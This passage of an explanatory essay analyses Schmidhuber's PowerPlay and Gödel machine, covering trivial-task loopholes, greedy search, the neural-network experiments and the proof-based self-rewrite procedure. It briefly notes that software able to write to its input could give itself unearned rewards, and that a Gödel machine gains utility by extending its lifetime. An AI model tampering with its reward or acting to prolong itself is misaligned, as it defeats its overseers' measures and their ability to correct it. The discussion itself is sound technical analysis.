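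If storage can grow without limit, the problems don't have to get harder. A short candidate could read the number of the last task from storage, add one, run the solver on the new number, and add an entry with an answer different from the solver's. Generalization doesn't prevent this, because the candidate always picks an answer the solver doesn't give. The same candidate would work in the next round, and its running time would grow very slowly as the numbers became longer.

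This would limit what PowerPlay can learn. If the candidate passes when the time limit is $2^{40}$, no round needs to go beyond that limit until the numbers become much longer. Until then, PowerPlay could not learn a task that needs a limit of $2^{50}$, however valuable, unless something it learned in the meantime allowed it to solve the task under a lower limit. Raising the probability of successful candidates would make this worse, since the trivial candidate would pass at a lower limit each time it succeeded.

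Schmidhuber's point about reuse doesn't rule this out. He applies it to growing storage too, but he claims only that reuse will "often" be easier, and whether it is depends on the tasks. Related tasks, such as moving a robot arm to different positions, offer a lot to reuse, but a list of names and randomly chosen phone numbers offers almost nothing, because knowing a thousand of the numbers doesn't help with the next one. Schmidhuber points out that most pairs of strings have no information in common, so access to one string barely shortens the shortest program for the other. If the designer lets PowerPlay choose from all computable tasks, unrelated facts are always available.

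Variant II, which penalizes the solver's length, offers some protection, but the designer has to set the penalty correctly. Take the earlier example, with $t_{max} = 100$ and $r_{new} = 120$, and assume that a new entry adds 100 bits and takes 10 steps to look up. With $\alpha = 1$, learning the entry lowers the cost by 210 and the added length raises it by 100, so PowerPlay accepts the change. With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning the entry lowers the cost by only 84, so PowerPlay rejects the change. But it then also rejects any self-made task that adds 88 bits or more to the solver, unless the change saves time elsewhere. The formula doesn't distinguish an arbitrary fact from a skill of the same length that will be useful later.

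A more reliable remedy is to restrict the solver and the task space so that every task has something in common with others and the solver cannot store them all separately. Problems then get harder because of the designer's choice of solver and tasks as much as because of PowerPlay's rule. Schmidhuber partly acknowledges this when he writes that experiments with different kinds of solver are needed to analyze these effects.

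Even when the problems get harder, the rounds may not take longer. A task that the current solver learns in a few seconds may have been much too hard for the first one. Schmidhuber expects the system to find it more and more difficult to invent new tasks without forgetting old ones, just as people find it harder to learn truly new behavior after early childhood. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the search time need not grow, because new solutions can reuse parts of old ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how much capacity the solver has left and how much the tasks have in common.

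### The cost of being greedy

Computer scientists would call PowerPlay's search greedy, because it picks the task that takes the least computation without taking into account where that task will lead. By contrast, the agent in Schmidhuber's formal theory of creativity plans its learning over its whole future.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a version of the theory based on data compression. The agent stores everything it observes, and a learning program tries to find ever shorter descriptions of this history. Whenever the program improves, the agent receives a curiosity reward, for example the number of bits saved. If a newly discovered regularity shortens the description from 1,000,000 bits to 990,000, the reward is 10,000. The old and new descriptions must cover the same history, or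 the agent could earn rewards just by observing something simple.

An agent that sits in the dark gets no such reward, because its observations are already easy to compress. An agent in front of a screen full of random noise gets none either, because its observations will never become compressible. The agent does best by looking for things that it can't yet compress but will soon learn to. If there are no other rewards, its aim at time $t$ is to maximize

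$$u(t) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r_{int}(\tau) \;\middle|\; h(\leq t)\right]$$

where $r_{int}(\tau)$ is the curiosity reward at time $\tau$ and $h(\leq t)$ is the history so far. As in the Gödel machine's utility function, $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value and $T$ is the end of the agent's life. Because the sum covers all future rewards, the agent may spend a long time on something that brings little progress at first, if it expects this to bring more later.

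Suppose there are 100 easy tasks that each take an hour and bring one unit of learning progress. There is also a hard skill that takes 50 hours to learn and brings no progress by itself, but lets the learner make ten units of progress an hour from then on. In 100 hours, PowerPlay would learn the easy tasks and make 100 units of progress. An agent that looked ahead would learn the hard skill first and make 500.

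Schmidhuber lists this as a drawback of PowerPlay, which may "sacrifice large long-term gains for small short-term gains". He expects the delay to be temporary, because a general solver with limited capacity should soon run out of easy tasks. He makes the same assumption in his reply about trivial tasks, and it fails here in the same cases. PowerPlay never gets to the hard skill if the easy tasks don't run out.

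PowerPlay may also discard all of its experience except the tasks it has solved, while the agent in the formal theory can still earn a reward for explaining something it observed long ago and didn't understand at the time. Schmidhuber suggests removing this difference by storing the whole history and letting PowerPlay choose "compress the history further" as a task.

The case for acting greedily is that looking ahead is difficult. To maximize $u(t)$, the agent has to predict how much it will learn from experiences it hasn't had yet. Schmidhuber describes an optimal way to choose its actions, based on Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, but no computer can carry it out in finite time. Ordinary reinforcement learning is practical but has no guarantee here, because the reward for exploring something shrinks as the agent learns about it. Schmidhuber also proposes giving $u(t)$ to a Gödel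 machine as its utility function, but this option depends on how hard the necessary proofs are to find.

PowerPlay avoids the prediction problem by checking only whether a change works now. This requires only a finite test, which is why researchers have been able to run PowerPlay. But the system cannot distinguish a skill that leads to no others from one that would help it learn many more.

### Tasks from outside

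PowerPlay's rule doesn't take usefulness into account, so a robot could learn to wave its arm in thousands of different patterns and never learn to pick up a cup. The formal theory doesn't solve this problem either, because compression progress is not the same as usefulness to people.

Schmidhuber describes two ways of adding tasks from outside. In the first, a user specifies the task for some of the rounds, and the search only has to find a solver that can do it and still passes the test. The solver can use its new code in later tasks, so a user who regularly sets tasks could push the system in a useful direction. However, the round doesn't end until the search succeeds, so a task that is too hard would hold up everything else unless the self-directed search continued in parallel.

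The second way is to copy the solver and use the copy as the starting point for the outside task, without requiring the copy to keep its old skills. This can be much faster, because the search can change any part of the copy. Similarly, Schmidhuber pictures infants learning to control their hands in play and later using this skill to get food.

Practising on self-made tasks can speed up the search for a solution to an outside task or, as Schmidhuber concedes, slow it down, depending on what the tasks have in common. If OOPS does the searching and doesn't have to preserve old skills, an unhelpful repertoire only about doubles the search time, because half of the time still goes to fresh programs, which are as probable as they were before. The slowdown can be much greater if the solver has to keep all its old skills, because every candidate that affects them must pass retests, and a quick solution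 may be unacceptable because it breaks one of them.

Play also takes time. In the Hanoi experiment, 0.3 days of practice with ones and twos saved years of searching, by Schmidhuber's estimate. Practice on something unrelated would have saved nothing. Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series of practice tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly. He isn't very worried about this for OOPS, because the problems people care about tend to be related and teachers usually set tasks with similar solutions. That argument is weaker for PowerPlay, which has no teacher and picks whatever takes the least computation. Schmidhuber considers the benefits of curiosity obvious in the real world, but he leaves it to future theory and experiments to establish when self-made tasks help solve outside ones faster.

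One outside task could speed up PowerPlay itself. A candidate could give the solver a description of the current round's goal and have it propose a suitable new task and a changed solver. If the solver has become good enough at general problem solving, its suggestions may narrow the search even if many are wrong. Each suggestion would still have to pass the correctness demonstration, so a bad one would waste time but could not damage the repertoire.

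## What the PowerPlay experiments showed

Rupesh Srivastava and Bas Steunebrink, who worked with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, programmed PowerPlay and ran it on two kinds of neural network. They and their colleagues presented the first results in *Continually adding self-invented problems to the repertoire* at a conference in San Diego in 2012, and published a longer version in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2013. The 2013 paper describes one experiment with points in a square and another with a photograph, neither of which allowed any forgetting.

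### Points in a square

In the first experiment, the solver is a feedforward network, in which signals run only from input to output. It receives the two coordinates of a point in a square and outputs a number. The point is labeled 1 if the number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The line between the two labels in the square is called the decision boundary, and its shape shows how complicated the network's rule is.

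Each candidate is a string of bits. The string 0 stands for the task of simplifying the network by shrinking its weights, on the assumption that smaller weights make it simpler. If a string starts with 1, the remaining bits form a number, which a pseudo-random generator turns into a point. The task is then to give this point the opposite of the label the network currently gives it, so the old network always fails.

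To learn the new point, the network trains by gradient descent on all the points so far. One step of computing time is one pass of a single point through the network, forward or backward, so a round of training on 20 points takes 40 steps. The search goes through stages $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and at stage $m$ it runs every candidate of at most $m$ bits for up to $2^{m - length}$ steps. At stage 10, the 1-bit candidate 0 gets 512 steps. A 4-bit candidate gets 64, which is enough for one round of training on 20 points, and a 10-bit candidate gets one, which is too few to be useful.

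Srivastava and colleagues estimate that simplification takes roughly half of the search time. This seems right only when the search succeeds with very short strings. If every string that starts with 1 counts as a candidate, the strings of each length together get as much time as the string 0, so simplification's share falls as the search reaches longer strings.

Before any training, the decision boundary can have any shape. The simplification tasks soon straighten it, and for the next few tasks PowerPlay picks points that the network can learn by moving a straight line. After that the boundary bends, and it grows more crooked as the experiment continues. Srivastava and colleagues call this a new developmental stage.

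The boundary bends because a straight line can't separate every pattern of labels. It can separate any three points, whatever their labels, if they aren't in a row. It may fail with four, for example when two opposite corners of a square have one label and the other two corners have the other. The current boundary misclassifies each new point, so sooner or later the labels are likely to form a pattern that a straight line can't separate.

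The experiment supports the claim that PowerPlay moves from simple tasks to more complex ones, at least for a network of fixed size that has to share its weights among all tasks. The evidence consists of pictures of the boundary after successive tasks. But the network isn't learning facts, because the labels are arbitrary: a point gets the label 1 just because the network output 0 for it at the time. Srivastava and colleagues report no search times, so the experiment can't confirm their argument that harder tasks need not take longer to find.

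### A network that can stop itself

The second experiment uses a self-delimiting recurrent network. A recurrent network's connections form loops, so it can compute for many steps, and with enough neurons it can compute anything an ordinary PC can. This one also has a halt neuron, which ends the computation when its activation exceeds a threshold.

The name comes from theoretical computer science, where a self-delimiting program determines its own length while it runs. The program reads another instruction only when it reaches an empty address, and it is complete when it reaches a halt instruction. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* applies this idea to networks by treating the weights that a run uses as the program. The neurons are divided into groups, and only the neuron with the strongest input in each group can be active at any time. Inactive neurons send no signals, so their outgoing connections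 have no effect. If a run uses 600 of 1,120 connections, those 600 weights are its program, and changing the other 520 would not affect the run.

The software saves a lot of work by ignoring all connections from inactive neurons and, after a failed candidate, resetting only the parts of the network that the candidate used. It also records which connections each task uses, so PowerPlay can skip unnecessary retests.

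### Moving a window over a photograph

The network in the experiment has 20 groups of four neurons and 1,120 connections, wired mostly at random. Its visual input comes from a movable window of 81 by 81 pixels on a photograph of Lugano. The window supplies 25 numbers, each the average brightness of one patch. The patches are smallest in the middle, so the input is most detailed there. Four outputs move the window up, down, left or right, and four more set the size of the move at 3, 9, 27 or 81 pixels. If none of the direction outputs is strong enough, the window stays still.

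For a new task, the candidate's bits encode a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network receives as a constant extra input. PowerPlay then does the following:

1. It runs the current network on these numbers for up to half of the candidate's time. If the network halts, it can already do the task, and the candidate fails.
2. If the network doesn't halt, PowerPlay makes random changes to between one and fifteen weights and runs the changed network.
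3. If the changed network halts, PowerPlay reads the activations of three special neurons. This internal state becomes the goal of the new task.
4. The changed network must also reproduce the stored internal state for every old task. If it fails, PowerPlay tries other random changes until the time runs out.

The goal is whatever state the network happens to halt in, and only later networks have to reach that state. It doesn't have to be a new state. If the three special neurons can only be on or off, like the neurons in the groups, there are just eight possible goals, and many tasks must have the same goal.

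The candidate 0 again stands for simplification, which makes random changes and keeps those that reduce either the sum of the squared weights or the number of times the old tasks use a connection, as long as the other doesn't increase.

In eight hours on a standard PC, the network learned 67 new sequences, up to 27 steps long. It also made 273 successful simplifications, for a total of 340 tasks. These figures come from one run, although Srivastava and colleagues say results were consistent over many runs.

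A typical task used about 600 connections, but learning a new task changed only 2.9 weights on average. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to checking time, since PowerPlay can retest a small change faster. However, a random change to many weights is also more likely to break an old task, and PowerPlay rejects any change that does, no matter how fast the check is. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

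It is also unclear how much time the bookkeeping saved. If each task uses 600 of the 1,120 connections, changing three weights at random would affect about 90% of the old tasks, and PowerPlay would have to retest nearly all of them. The saving depends on whether the successful changes fall on connections that few tasks use. There is some evidence that such connections became more common. After 50 new sequences, all 50 still used the same 110 connections, most of which lead from the inputs, but the network had spread its tasks more widely over the others, so fewer connections served a large share of the tasks.

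Over time, the network came to use fewer connections on its oldest tasks, the first five sequences. Connection use occasionally rose on a task, but reductions on others made up for it. This is unsurprising, because PowerPlay spent much of its time looking for changes that reduced connection use. The number of steps in which the network produced any output also tended to fall. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was building internal representations of its interactions with the photograph.

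A less flattering explanation is that the network could drop any movement it didn't need to reach the final internal state, because the check compares only that state. A task that at first moved the window around the photograph could later be solved without moving it at all. PowerPlay guaranteed that the network could still produce all 67 final states, but not that it could still make the original movements.

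### How far this was from the theory

Both experiments replaced the general parts of PowerPlay with simpler ones:

| | Theory | Points in a square | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the solver | any program that edits it | gradient descent | random changes to a few weights |
| Possible tasks | anything with a computable check | give one point the opposite label | halt, then reproduce the final state |
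| Checking old skills | proof or test | test on all the points | test on the old tasks |
| Environment | possibly noisy and changing | none | one fixed photograph |

Using tests instead of proofs had little disadvantage here. The photograph never changes and the network is deterministic, so a network that passes a test will pass it again. For a finite list of tasks, testing the network on every task is as conclusive as a proof, though it may take longer.

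The search was a bigger compromise. In the experiments, a candidate's bits describe only the task, not how to change the solver. A fixed learning rule makes the change, and earlier successes help only through their effect on the weights. PowerPlay therefore tries tasks with short codes first, but with the photograph, finding the right weights in time also depends on luck.

*Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* describes a version of universal search for these networks, which the experiments didn't use. It assigns a probability to each possible value of each weight, and gives each run a share of the time equal to the product of the probabilities of all the weight values the run uses. If each weight can take three values with equal probability, a run that uses 600 connections gets a share of $3^{-600}$, or about $10^{-286}$, so a search from scratch would be hopeless. The method can raise the probability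 of weight values that have worked before, which would help with later tasks. Randomly changing a few weights in a network that already works takes much less computation, but it has none of the optimality guarantees of universal search.

### What the results support

The experiments showed that PowerPlay's search could keep succeeding. A network with 1,120 connections learned 67 tasks one after another, even though learning each one had to leave the earlier ones intact. This wasn't certain beforehand, because such a strict rule might have blocked all progress after a handful of tasks. The networks also didn't forget what PowerPlay tested, but the rule guarantees that in any run.

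The network learned 50 new sequences in its first 227 tasks but only 17 in the next 113, so the proportion of new sequences fell from 22% to 15%. The drop could be chance, since this was a single run, but it would also occur if new sequences were becoming harder to find than simplifications. An eight-hour run is too short to tell whether the process is open-ended.

The evidence for reuse is suggestive. A network that does a new task with 600 connections after changing three of them is clearly relying on a lot of existing structure. But any network with shared connections would look like this, even if its existing structure contributed nothing useful. One could measure the benefit by giving the 60th task to a fresh network and comparing how long each network takes to learn it. Srivastava and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

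The experiments also don't settle the objection that PowerPlay might fill its repertoire with trivia. The solver's fixed set of weights prevented it from storing each answer separately, but the tasks had no obvious use. Srivastava and colleagues compare the system to a playing baby whose parents can't see what a new skill means to it.

### Does play help with outside tasks?

The experiments did not test whether a system that has run PowerPlay for a while learns many user-provided tasks faster than one that hasn't, and this is the most important question they left open. Srivastava and colleagues set no outside tasks, but they planned to make this comparison and to find out under which conditions PowerPlay speeds up learning.

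*One Big Net For Everything* describes a design that could have been used to test whether earlier tasks help with later ones. When a new task arrives, two copies of the network work on it for equal time. One has learned all the earlier tasks. The other is untrained and serves as a "safety belt" in case earlier learning has made the first too biased. The test would be to record how often each copy finished first. However, Schmidhuber reports no experiments with this design, and most of its tasks come from users, so even a positive result would be weak evidence about self-made tasks. The system mainly decides when to work on each user's task. It skips any task it can't solve within a time limit, returns to it after learning others, and doubles the limit if a whole pass brings no success.

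Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, came closer to testing whether self-directed exploration helps with an outside goal. Their system resembles the curiosity systems of the 1990s more than PowerPlay. A controller network invents an experiment by writing the weights of a second network, which acts in a simulated world and then outputs a yes or a no. A third network, the model, predicts the answer beforehand, and the controller gets a reward when the prediction is wrong.

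In one simulation, an agent had to push itself through a field of forces. It lost 0.1 points per step and gained 100 for reaching a goal, but the training method gave the controller no information about where the goal was. Over 30 runs, the agent reached the goal more often per step with invented experiments than with random ones. When Herrmann and colleagues removed the reward for surprise, the agent usually never reached the goal. The random experiments lasted 50 steps on average and the invented ones 22.9, so the researchers also tried random experiments of about 20 steps, which did no better than the longer ones.

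The result shows that curiosity can help an agent find something valuable by chance. It doesn't show that the agent learns outside tasks faster afterwards, because the agent never had to learn one. The system also lacks PowerPlay's guarantee against forgetting, although its model keeps training on stored experiments, which makes forgetting less likely.

Herrmann and colleagues also found that the invented experiments grew longer over time, even though every step was penalized. They attribute this to the model having learned to predict the short ones. Similarly, with the points in the square, simple tasks ran out and more complex ones replaced them. In a second simulation, the experiments were pure computations without any environment, and the controller's reward was the amount by which a new experiment changed the model's predictions. This reward soon declined. The researchers point out that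 this is partly because each new experiment contributes less to the training as the number of stored experiments grows.

There is little to report on recent versions of PowerPlay. *Schmidhuber Problems* (cybertronai, 2026) is a catalogue of 58 experiments from Schmidhuber's work, reprogrammed to run on a laptop. It includes OOPS but not PowerPlay. *AGI-X0*, an undated hobby project by PtrMan, lists both PowerPlay and a self-delimiting network as finished but gives no results.

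Experiments with language models provide better evidence that self-made tasks can help with outside ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two models on coding problems the models had proposed, and the models' average scores on outside mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. A proposed problem earns a reward if the model solves it in some attempts but not all, which is a weaker form of PowerPlay's condition that the old solver must fail. The reward doesn't include PowerPlay's other two conditions, that the model can solve the new problem after training and can still solve the old ones.

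## How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

PowerPlay and experiments like it test a change by running the changed solver on tasks that end within a time limit. A Gödel machine usually can't do this, because its utility function covers the rest of its lifetime. It has to work out the consequences of a change before making it, and Schmidhuber's design accepts only a formal proof.

### The parts of the machine

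Schmidhuber describes the machine as a computer whose memory holds a string of bits, the state $s$. At every time step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which turns the old state into the new one by a fixed rule $F$:

$$s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$$

As in the utility function, $Env$ is the state of the world. The rule $F$ belongs to the hardware, so rewriting the software doesn't change it.

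In the machine's state, the variable $time$ counts the steps, $x$ holds the latest input from the world, $y$ holds the machine's output (for example, a control signal for a robot), and $p$ is the software. The software can't write to $time$ or $x$. Rewards arrive as inputs, so software that could write to $x$ could give itself rewards without earning them.

At the start, $p$ contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can be a standard method such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The solver can also perform badly, since the machine may replace it later. The proof searcher contains the axioms and a routine that tests proof techniques by universal search.

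A Gödel machine also has a scheduler, which divides time between the solver and the searcher because they run in parallel. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on PowerPlay's experiments and was trying to build a Gödel machine, mentions this component in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too. One of the simplest improvements Schmidhuber lists only changes how the time is divided, for example by giving the solver 90% instead of 50%.

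Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, specifies which programs may write to which parts of the memory. A proof technique can read all of the memory but write only to a scratch area, the proof it is building, and $switchprog$, the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. A faulty proof technique therefore can't damage the solver or the axioms. Once $switchprog$ runs, however, it may overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware. To protect against a bad rewrite, the machine needs a proof before it runs $switchprog$.

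### What the axioms describe

The initial proof searcher has six types of axioms:

| Type | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each instruction changes the state | the instruction counter goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | what inputs are worth, and what actions and computation cost | the input 11 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | how the world may react to the machine's outputs | the current input always reveals the full state of the world |
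| Uncertainty | arithmetic, probability and strings of bits | the rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | the contents of the memory at the start | bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 |
| Utility | the machine's goal | maximize the expected sum of future rewards |

The environment axioms contain the designer's assumptions about the world, which can be weak or strong. The designer might assume only that the world's reactions follow some probability distribution that a computer could calculate. A stronger assumption is the Speed Prior, Schmidhuber's name for a distribution under which reactions that take long to compute are improbable. The designer could even assume that the world is completely predictable and specify exactly what it will do. Stronger assumptions make it easier to prove things about the future, but they are more likely to be wrong.

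With the uncertainty axioms, the machine can reason about a world that it can't predict exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of a theorem that if certain bits of the machine's state and input have given values, there is a probability above 99.8% that the input will contain the pattern 011011 at some point in the next 15,597 steps. The theorem holds for every distribution that the environment axioms allow. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the objection that formal proofs make no sense in an uncertain world, and points out that researchers regularly prove theorems about how learning methods perform in random environments. But such theorems, like a Gödel machine's proofs, apply only where their assumptions hold.

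The designer can replace the usual utility function, $u = E_{\mu}[\sum r(\tau)]$, with any other that the formal language can express, such as reward per unit of time. Because the sum covers the rest of the machine's life, the machine can also gain utility by living longer. Schmidhuber imagines a robot that needs at least a liter of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots. It earns reward in proportion to its lifetime, which ends after 100 years at most, or earlier if it runs out of gasoline or falls off a cliff. The designer doesn't have to program the robot to avoid cliffs, because if it can prove that a change to its solver makes a fall less likely without reducing its reward in other ways, the change raises its expected reward.

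### How a program can contain its own description

The axioms that describe the initial software are also part of it. This looks circular, because a complete description of the software would have to include a description of the description, and so on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no finite string can contain a literal copy of itself along with anything else. For example, a 1,000-bit program has no room for a 1,000-bit copy of itself plus even one bit of other code.

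The solution is to store something shorter from which the program can compute the full description. Programs called quines, which print their own code, work this way. The same trick works in English:

> Write this text twice, first without and then with quotation marks: "Write this text twice, first without and then with quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the whole line. The quoted text is only about half of the line, but the reader uses it twice, which produces both halves. The quotation doesn't need to contain another quotation, so there is no infinite regress.

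Zhang and colleagues trace this to a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure $f$ that turns one program into another, some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$. If $f$ turns each program into one that prints that program's code, $e$ is a quine. If $f$ turns each program into one that analyzes that program's code, $e$ analyzes its own code. A program can therefore do any computation on its own code that it could do on another program's.

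For the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber needs only the simplest case, a program that can print the software it belongs to. In the axioms, a short rule can replace a bit-by-bit list of the initial software if it can produce, for any $m$ and $n$, the axiom that gives bits $m$ to $n$ at time 1. This is easy on an ordinary computer, because a program can read its own code from memory. Zhang and colleagues note that a system whose hardware gives it access to its own code doesn't need to carry a description of itself.

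### One rewrite, step by step

A proof technique can calculate whatever it likes in the scratch area. To change the proof or $switchprog$, it has to use one of six instructions:

- **get-axiom(n)** adds axiom $n$ to the proof.
- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies inference rule $k$ to theorems $m$ and $n$ and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the proof technique stops.
- **delete-theorem(m)** removes a theorem to free up memory. Later steps can no longer use it.
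- **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the current state and adds their values to the proof as a theorem.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies a program from the scratch area into $switchprog$.
- **check()** tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running $switchprog$, and starts it if so.

None of these instructions can add an invalid step, so the machine only has to look at the last line of a finished proof.

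The instruction state2theorem lets an observation count as a theorem. Schmidhuber includes it because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. For example, if a proof technique calls state2theorem on bits 6 to 9 at step 7,770,000, it might get the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555, because the instruction takes 5,555 steps. Some parts of the memory, such as the counter that holds the address of the current instruction, change while the machine reads them. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits might change, and if they might, it adds nothing to the proof.

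A rewrite begins when a proof technique writes a program in the scratch area and copies it into $switchprog$. The technique then extends the proof line by line until it reaches the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The variable $switchbit$ is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the state is unchanged except that $switchbit$ takes the value shown. Both sides of the inequality therefore describe the same machine and world at time $t_1$, differing only in $switchbit$. On the left, $switchprog$ takes over, while on the right, the machine keeps running its current software, so the solver keeps working and the proof searcher keeps looking for other rewrites.

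The time $t_1$ has to lie in the future, because finishing and checking the proof takes time. If a proof technique reached the target theorem at step 900,000 and the theorem was about step 900,000, it would be out of date before the machine could act on it. The technique might choose step 1,000,000 instead. When it calls check(), the machine does the following:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
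2. It works out whether there is enough time to set $switchbit$ to 1 before $t_1$. If there isn't, check() ends and nothing changes.
3. It sets $switchbit$ to 1 and waits until $t_1$ has passed.
4. It hands control to $switchprog$.

Nothing else in the initial software can set $switchbit$ or start $switchprog$.

The proof only has to show which side of the inequality is greater, so the machine may not need to calculate either utility. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. He says it may be easy to prove this rewrite worthwhile, whatever the exact utilities are, if it takes very little time compared with the machine's remaining lifetime. That may be too optimistic, because it is hard for a machine to prove that it can trust a successor that also relies on proofs.

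Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse. He illustrates this with an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't have time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it will go hungry if it doesn't leave now. It can change its plans just enough to set off, and choose the route later. In general, he expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones, because they leave most later decisions open.

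A drawback of the relaxed version is that the machine may also accept changes that achieve nothing. If two programs are provably equally good and switching between them loses no utility, the machine could switch from one to the other and back again without making progress.

### Pressing a lever

Schmidhuber gives an example in which the proof is short. The machine's best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and each press brings a reward. Its initial solver is AIXI(t,l), a version of Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI with limits on running time and program length. Schmidhuber explains in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* that this solver has a long set-up phase before it acts. During this phase, it examines every proof up to a length $L$, looking for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. This takes $O(L \cdot 2^L)$ steps. Hutter's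 analysis treats that time as a constant, but the Gödel machine's utility function counts every step.

Schmidhuber gives no figures, so suppose that the machine's lifetime is $10^{10}$ steps and that each lever press takes one step and brings one unit of reward. The axioms also establish that no program can earn more than one unit per step. If the set-up phase takes exactly $L \cdot 2^L$ steps and $L$ is 30, it lasts about $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ steps, more than three times the machine's lifetime, so without a rewrite the solver would never press the lever.

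A proof technique now sets $switchprog$ to a loop that does nothing but press the lever, and it chooses $t_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$. The machine then has 9,999,000,000 steps left:

| When the machine starts pressing | Total reward after $t_1$ |
|---|---|
| at $t_1$ | 9,999,000,000 |
| 1 step later | 9,998,999,999 |
| 1,000 steps later | 9,998,999,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 steps later | 8,999,000,000 |
| never | 0 |

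The machine loses one unit for every step of delay. The first row is the left side of the target theorem, and the other rows are possible values of the right side. Any later rewrite would start at least one step after $t_1$, the solver would earn nothing in the meantime, and no program can earn more than one unit per step. The right side therefore can't exceed 9,998,999,999. This bound applies to every rewrite the searcher could find, so the machine can prove the theorem without working out which possible value would occur or which programs the searcher would find if it continued.

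After the rewrite, the proof searcher never runs again. In *2006* (2007), his survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber says that such a rewrite can still be optimal. It is optimal here because no later rewrite could have increased the reward.

The proof depends heavily on the known maximum. Suppose there might be a second lever that gives two units per press. If the searcher would need a billion steps to find it and switch, waiting would bring 17,998,000,000 units, almost twice as much as pressing the first lever from the start. To justify the loop, the machine would have to prove that the second lever doesn't exist, or that finding it is too unlikely or would take too long. It might do better to replace only the solver, and collect units from the first lever while the search continues.

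### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber uses a theorem to argue that a Gödel machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than the ones close to it but worse than others further away. A greedy search can get stuck this way. The machine might seem as greedy as PowerPlay because it runs the first $switchprog$ that comes with a proof, just as PowerPlay accepts the first change that passes its test.

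*Suppose that the utility function is formalizable and the formal system is consistent. Then every rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal, which here means that running this switchprog now has a higher utility than letting the search continue and switching to some other program later.*

In his proof, the machine can either run $switchprog$ at $t_1$ or go on searching. The second option includes every $switchprog$ that the searcher could find later, even if there are infinitely many. If one of them were worth waiting for, going on would have at least as much utility as switching. Assuming that the system is consistent, the machine could not then have proved that switching was better.

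This means that provably none of the later alternatives is "worth waiting for", as Schmidhuber puts it in *The New AI*. The relaxed target theorem is slightly weaker, since it establishes only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

A greedy machine would switch to the loop as soon as it found that the loop earned more than the stuck solver. The Gödel machine has to compare switching now with waiting, since it might still find the second lever. It can also accept a short-term loss. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. Suppose it would otherwise earn the same reward every year, and earns nothing during construction. Building the hardware then increases its lifetime reward if its yearly reward afterward rises by more than about 11%.

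The left side of the target theorem also covers the whole future. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that a useful rewrite might allow destructive ones later. Suppose a rewrite earns an extra 1,000 units but weakens the check on later rewrites, and one of those then loses 5,000. The utility of the first rewrite includes that loss, so the rewrite is worse than making no change. A machine with true axioms could not prove that it is better.

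The same reasoning explains why the machine doesn't need a separate mechanism to judge changes to its proof searcher. A better proof searcher is valuable only because it leads to more utility later, and the target theorem already counts that utility. Schmidhuber says that all the levels collapse into one, so the machine doesn't need an endless series of higher-level methods, each judging improvements to the one below.

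The machine can change its axioms if it proves under the old axioms that the change is useful. For example, it might add a theorem that took 10,000 steps to derive, so that later proofs can use it immediately. It can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the current one.

### Why the rewrite may not be the best program

The rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular proof searcher would go on to find, so it may not be the best program there is. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem expresses optimality relative to whichever initial proof searcher the designer chooses.

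Suppose the machine in the lever world finds a clumsy program that spends 1,000 steps tidying up its memory before the first press. A simple, better program would press the lever immediately. If the searcher would find the better program and start it 50 steps after $t_1$, waiting would bring 950 units more than switching to the clumsy program, so the target theorem for the clumsy program would be false. If the searcher would need 5,000 steps, switching would bring 4,000 units more than waiting, so the theorem would be true. If the machine proved it, the clumsy program would count as globally optimal, even though it would earn 1,000 units less than the better program would if started at the same time.

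A worse proof searcher therefore makes it easier for a rewrite to count as optimal. If the searcher would find nothing else for the rest of the machine's lifetime, any provable improvement on the current software qualifies, however small. The theorem also applies only to rewrites that the machine makes, so it holds trivially for a Gödel machine that never proves a target theorem and runs its initial solver unchanged until the end. Whether the machine finds any proofs in time depends on how much computation the search takes, which the theorem doesn't address.

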